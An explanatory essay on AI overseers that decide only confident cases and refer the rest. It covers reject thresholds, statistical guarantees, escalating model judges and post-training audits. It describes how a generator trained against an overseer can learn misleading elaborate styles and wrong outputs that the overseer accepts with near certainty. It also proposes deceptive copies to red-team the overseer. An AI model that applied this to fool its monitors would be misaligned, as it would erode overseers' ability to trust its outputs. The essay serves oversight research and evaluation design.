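Researchers testing whether this training helps human overseers should report how often the overseers accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. The researchers should also report where the wrong outputs came from, because an ordinary mistake, an error planted by a researcher and an error that remained after thousands of steps of training against an overseer may not be equally hard to catch.

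Researchers need to measure confidence separately from accuracy because people can become more accurate while making more confident errors. Suppose that before the AI is trained this way, judges accept 30 of 100 wrong outputs, five of them with near certainty. After training, they accept only 20, but 15 of those with near certainty. The judges make fewer mistakes but are less likely to recheck the ones they make.

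Researchers can encourage judges to report their confidence honestly by basing their pay on a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. For example, they could pay $9 minus $9 times the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). A judge with no idea would then earn $6.75 by saying 50%, but would average only $4.50 by claiming certainty. This reverses the incentive in Wen and colleagues' programming task.

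Researchers should record how long people take to reach wrong verdicts as well as right ones, and test more than one time limit. If people misjudge a tangled but correct solution only because it takes longer to follow, their accuracy should recover when they have ten minutes instead of 45 seconds. But if an output exploits something people don't know or don't think to check, extra time may only make them surer of the wrong verdict.

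## When can an overseer act on its confident verdicts and refer the rest?

An overseer can use *selective classification*, deciding only the cases it is confident about and referring the rest, usually to a person or a more capable model. This saves reviewers work, but the overseer's confident errors are not reviewed.

### How confident is confident enough?

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for choosing which cases to refer. Let q be the probability that the overseer's verdict is right, which is the larger of v and 1 − v. Suppose a review costs 1 unit and always gives the right answer, and an error costs C units. Deciding a case then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C and referring it costs 1, so the overseer should decide only if

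q ≥ 1 − 1/C.

If one error is as bad as 20 extra reviews, the overseer should decide a case itself only when it is at least 95% confident. At 90% confidence, the expected harm from deciding equals two reviews, so referring the case, which takes one review, is better. At 99%, the expected harm equals a fifth of a review, so deciding is better.

One kind of error can be worse than the other. If wrongly accepting an output is as bad as doing 100 reviews, and wrongly rejecting one is as bad as doing 10, the overseer should accept only when v is at least 0.99 but can reject whenever v is 0.1 or less.

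Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get a share e of the referred cases wrong, the expected loss from a referral is 1 + eC, and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/C − e. With C = 20 and reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time, the overseer should decide cases itself when it is at least 85% confident.

Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the referral rate at different thresholds. Suppose lowering the threshold from 95% to 90% means 1,000 fewer referrals. Each of those cases has a 5% to 10% chance of error, so the change adds 50 to 100 errors. This calculation doesn't require true labels, but the overseer must be calibrated. If verdicts given at 95% are right only 85% of the time, the expected loss from deciding such a case is equivalent to three reviews instead of one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities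 contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

A developer who doesn't trust the overseer's probabilities can measure its error rate instead. Lowering the confidence threshold raises the share of cases the overseer decides, but usually also raises the error rate among them. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) called this the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

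Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a procedure for choosing a point on this trade-off with a guaranteed error rate. It takes a finished classifier and a set of labelled cases, and tries a series of thresholds. For each one, it counts the n cases above the threshold and the k errors among them, then solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ

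for b, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The solution is the error rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be only δ. If b is below the target, the procedure tries a lower threshold, and if not, a higher one. Testing several thresholds gives luck several chances, so the procedure divides δ among them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this to a network that classified small photographs with about 93.5% accuracy. They used about 5,000 labelled photographs to set the thresholds and allowed a 0.1% chance that the guarantee would fail. These were the results on other photographs:

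| Target error rate | Share decided | Error rate among decided cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |

The procedure uses confidence only to rank the cases, so it works even if the probabilities are wrong. But if confident verdicts are no more accurate than doubtful ones, no threshold will meet a strict target, and the classifier has to refer almost everything.

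### Model judges that refer doubtful cases

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used a similar method for language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. A cheap model judges first. If it isn't confident enough, a stronger model judges, and if the strongest model isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict. They measured confidence by prompting each model several times with different examples of human choices and averaging the probabilities.

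The target in one test was for the judges to agree with people on at least 85% of the cases the judges decided. The cases came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The thresholds were set on 500 labelled cases, and the test was repeated with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Share decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
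| GPT-4, treating its confidence as calibrated | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, using the agreement observed on the labelled cases | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, using an upper limit on disagreement | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The third method fails almost half the time because it doesn't account for chance variation in the labelled sample. The last method allowed for a 10% chance of failure and failed in 9% of runs. It also needed GPT-4 for only 17.5% of the cases it decided. The cases that the judges declined to decide were also harder for people, who agreed with one another less often on them. The guarantee covers only agreement with people, so it doesn't protect against an answer that misleads both people and judges.

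Later systems let the overseer do more before it refers a case to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had a judge mark answers to factual questions from memory. If unsure, it searched the web and judged again, and if still unsure, it referred the case. With a target error rate of 20%, one small judge decided 7% of cases in the Natural Questions dataset without web search and 82% with it. With a target of 5%, it decided almost none, even with web search. The formal guarantee applies to thresholds fixed in advance, but the main results use thresholds chosen from many pairs, so Badshah and colleagues also report a more cautious version that corrects for this selection.

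*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns only a verdict and its probabilities. The system referred a pair of answers to GPT-6 when JEV's confidence was below 90%. On 1,610 pairs, the combination was right 93.4% of the time and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone, which was right 92.5% of the time. In a later live test on two new sets of problems, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. With stricter thresholds, each chosen using 100 labelled pairs, the system referred 74% of pairs and matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly.

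JEV's confidence was much less useful when the writing style was misleading. One benchmark includes plainer and more elaborate versions of the same answers. Among the pairs JEV judged with at least 90% confidence, it was wrong on 1.5% when the better answer was the more elaborate one, and on 7.9% when the worse answer was. These answers didn't come from a generator trained to fool JEV, but a generator rewarded for getting its answers accepted could easily learn to write elaborately.

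Referring a case to a stronger model also can't correct an error that both models make. On a set of difficult problems, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong, but made the same errors on the other 15.

### What training the generator does to the review load

Suppose an overseer sorts 10,000 outputs a day. At first, it decides 60% of them and is wrong on 1% of those. After the developer trains the generator to produce outputs that the overseer can classify confidently, the overseer decides 90% but is wrong on 3% of those. The last three rows of the table give the daily total of reviews and errors, with errors converted to an equivalent number of reviews.

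| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Cases referred | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors among decided cases | 60 | 270 |
| Total cost if an error costs 10 reviews | 4,600 | 3,700 |
| Total cost if an error costs 20 reviews | 5,200 | 6,400 |
| Total cost if an error costs 100 reviews | 10,000 | 28,000 |

Training saves 3,000 reviews a day, or 37.5 hours at 45 seconds per review, but adds 210 errors. It is worthwhile only if the average error does less damage than the loss of about 11 minutes of a reviewer's time, which is enough for about 14.3 reviews (3,000/210). That might be true of a badly tagged photograph, but it is unlikely to be true of a wrong medical explanation. If the average error does more damage than losing the time for about 33 reviews, the developer would do better to have people review all 10,000 outputs than to use the overseer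 after training.

These figures assume that reviewers are always right, so they may understate the training's benefit. If reviewers get a share e of the referred cases wrong, total errors are 60 + 4,000e before training and 270 + 1,000e after it. The totals are equal when e is 7%. Above that, the training reduces both reviews and errors, so it is worthwhile however serious an error is. If avoiding one error is worth 20 reviews, the training is worthwhile once reviewers are wrong on more than 2% of referred cases. Such rates are realistic, since the people who judged difficult programs for Wen and colleagues were wrong on 31% of them even before the generator was trained.

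The developer could also raise the threshold after training. Suppose a stricter threshold lets the overseer decide 7,500 cases with a 1% error rate and refer the other 2,500 for review. If an error counts as much as 20 reviews, the total falls from the original 5,200 to 2,500 + 75 × 20 = 4,000. But this works only if errors tend to have lower scores than correct verdicts. If the generator has learned to produce wrong outputs that score 0.999, a stricter threshold removes good outputs first.

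### Why the old threshold loses its guarantee

The guarantee, like the margin bounds for classifiers, no longer holds once training has changed the outputs, because the labelled sample contains little or no evidence about the kinds of output that training has moved above the threshold.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which sets thresholds for checking the tool calls that AI systems make, includes a bound on how much worse a fixed threshold can get. If the expected loss was at most α on the old distribution P, then on a new distribution Q it is at most

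α + TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under P and Q. In the example, a loss is a case that the overseer decides and gets wrong. This happened on 60 of the 10,000 old outputs, so α is 0.6%. The probability that the overseer is confident rose from 60% to 90%, so the distance is at least 30 percentage points, and the best guarantee this bound can give is a loss rate of at most 30.6%. The real loss rate after training is 2.7%, but nobody can know that from the old labels. The guarantee gets weaker as training increases the overseer's confidence.

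A threshold can still work after the generator changes if the new generator hasn't adapted to the overseer. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The judges still met each target in more than 90% of runs. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, when most of the top results had changed, and error rates stayed below the targets. Nobody had optimised the new material in either test to raise the judge's score.

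Reweighting the old labeled outputs to resemble the new ones may not help either. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five versions of a chatbot, using GPT-5's ratings as the truth. Estimates made by reweighting answers from an existing version ranked pairs of versions correctly less than half the time. Estimates made from fresh answers, with a judge calibrated on a small set of GPT-5's ratings, ranked 94% of pairs correctly. Reweighting did poorly because the existing version had rarely written the kinds of answer typical of the others, and reweighting cannot add answers that are missing from the data.

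### Auditing the confident verdicts

Fresh labels restore the guarantee. After a round of training, the developer can take these steps:

1. Freeze the generator, the overseer and the threshold.
2. Run the generator on new problems and draw a random sample from the overseer's confident verdicts.
3. Find out the truth about each sampled case without relying on the overseer.
4. Calculate the upper limit on the error rate from the binomial formula.
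5. If the limit is too high, choose a new threshold and check it on another sample, or go back to an earlier version of the generator.

With no errors in n audited cases, the formula reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ. For n = 300 and δ = 0.05, b is 0.99%, so the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

| Errors found in 300 cases | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
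| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 9 | 5.2% |

In the example, the error rate after training is 3%, so an audit of 300 cases would find about nine errors and would almost certainly find at least one. To pass reliably, an overseer needs an error rate well below the target. If its true error rate is 1%, it has only about a 5% chance of getting through the audit without an error, and even at 0.2% the chance is only 55%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

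Developers should sample the kind of verdict where errors matter most. If only 90 of the 300 verdicts are acceptances and all 90 are right, the rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 3.3%. A developer who mainly fears wrong acceptances should therefore draw all 300 cases from the confident acceptances. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* points out that a limit on the overall error rate also permits a much higher rate within a small group, such as one subject. If 5% of all confident verdicts concern medicine and 1% of all confident verdicts are wrong, up to 20% of the medical verdicts could be wrong.

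An audit needs accurate labels. A reviewer with 45 seconds may miss the same mistake as the overseer, so auditors need more time, expert knowledge or a way to test the answer directly. If each audited case takes ten times as long as an ordinary review, auditing 300 cases takes as much time as the 3,000 reviews that training saves in a day. An audit of that size is reasonable once per round of training, but not every day.

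The developer has to repeat the audit after each further round, because the generator can adapt again. Ten audits, each with a 5% chance of giving too low a limit, have up to a 40% chance of at least one failure if they are independent. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the developer can set δ to 0.005 for each audit, which raises the number of error-free cases needed from about 300 to about 530. The guarantee would no longer hold if the developer kept drawing new samples until one passed.

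Landesberg and Narayan tested a similar audit. They calibrated a judge's scores on one chatbot, then used fresh true ratings to check whether the scores were right on average for other chatbots. The calibration held for three but failed for one that they had told to be unhelpful, whose answers the judge overrated. If the check fails, their rule is to recalibrate or make no claim about quality. But an average can hide confident errors, because overrated bad answers may cancel out underrated good ones. A selective overseer therefore also needs an audit of its confident verdicts.

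Raising the threshold after a failed audit sometimes works. When the worse answer was the more elaborate one, JEV was wrong on 26 of the 151 pairs it judged with 90% to 95% confidence, but on only 5 of the 354 it judged with at least 99% confidence. A 99% threshold would therefore have let the combined system match GPT-6, but the system would have referred 76% of the pairs. If the generator had been trained on JEV's scores, the errors might well have been among JEV's most confident verdicts instead.

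Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, worked out how to loosen a threshold safely when the people being judged respond to it. Their method starts by referring every case. In each round, it draws fresh labelled cases and loosens the threshold only if

measured error + allowance for sampling luck + allowance for the response

stays within the target. The last term grows with the size of the change. Suppose the target is 5%, and a slightly looser threshold would have given an error rate of 2% on the fresh cases. If the two allowances are 1% each, the total is 4% and the change is safe.

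The method was tested on a simulated lender that automatically approved low-risk applicants and sent the rest to human reviewers. Applicants could lower their predicted risk if that would get them approved, without becoming any more likely to repay. The method kept the error rate within the target when it allowed for a large enough response from applicants. A real lender would have to estimate the size of that response. A generator in training is harder to handle, because its outputs can keep changing while the threshold stays the same.

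### A test for real ease

An audit shows whether confident verdicts are accurate, but not why there are more of them. To find out whether outputs have become easier to judge, a developer could test the generator on the same new problems before and after training, using problems with trustworthy answers. A third version, trained for the same length of time on correctness alone, would help as a comparison, because a generator that makes fewer mistakes reduces confident errors even if its outputs are no clearer.

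The comparison should include separate scores for right and wrong outputs. Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 outputs in the earlier example are right and 3,000 are wrong, both before and after training. The next table shows two ways referrals could fall from 4,000 to 1,000.

| | Before training | After: real ease | After: some false confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confidently accepted | 4,480 | 6,430 | 6,430 |
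| Right, confidently rejected | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Right, referred | 2,500 | 550 | 550 |
| Wrong, confidently accepted | 40 | 40 | 250 |
| Wrong, confidently rejected | 1,460 | 2,510 | 2,300 |
| Wrong, referred | 1,500 | 450 | 450 |

The last two columns have the same number of referrals and the same results for right outputs. They differ in only 210 of the 10,000 cases, which are wrong outputs that the overseer rejects in the second-to-last column and accepts in the last. Between these columns, overall accuracy on decided cases falls only from 99.3% to 97.0%, but the share of wrong outputs that the overseer confidently accepts rises from 1.3% to 8.3%. Even in the last column, the overseer judges most of the newly decided cases correctly, so the same training can make some outputs easier to judge and make the overseer wrongly confident about others.

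The developer should have the same outputs judged by a second overseer that it hasn't used to train the generator or to choose between saved versions of it. If a calculation has become clearer, other readers should also find it easier to mark correctly. If only the original overseer has become more confident, the generator has probably learned that overseer's tastes. Since models often share mistakes, the developer should also compare both overseers' verdicts with the true answers. People with plenty of time would make a better second overseer than another model of the same kind.

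The generator's ordinary mistakes may be easy to catch because nothing has rewarded it for hiding them, so the developer should also collect wrong outputs written to persuade. One way is to train a deceptive copy of each version of the generator against the frozen overseer, using the same number of steps for each, and count how many wrong outputs the overseer confidently accepts. Another is to rewrite a fixed set of wrong answers in the style of each version. If the overseer accepts more of them in the new style, the style is misleading. If the overseer rejects all of 300 randomly chosen persuasive outputs, its acceptance rate is probably below 1%, but only for outputs from the attacker that produced them.

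Finally, the developer should check that the generator hasn't simply moved to easier content. Using the same problems prevents it from choosing easier questions, but it can still give vaguer answers or decline to answer. Someone who doesn't know which version wrote which output could list the checkable claims in each, and the developer could then count how many correct and specific claims remain after training. For example, if 1,200 of the 3,000 outputs that newly receive confident verdicts leave out a date, figure or step that the earlier version included, those outputs may be easier to judge only because of the omissions.

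The developer should report all these results separately for problems the generator usually solves and problems it usually gets wrong. A rise in confident acceptances on the harder problems is a warning sign, because the generator often has no right answer to explain.
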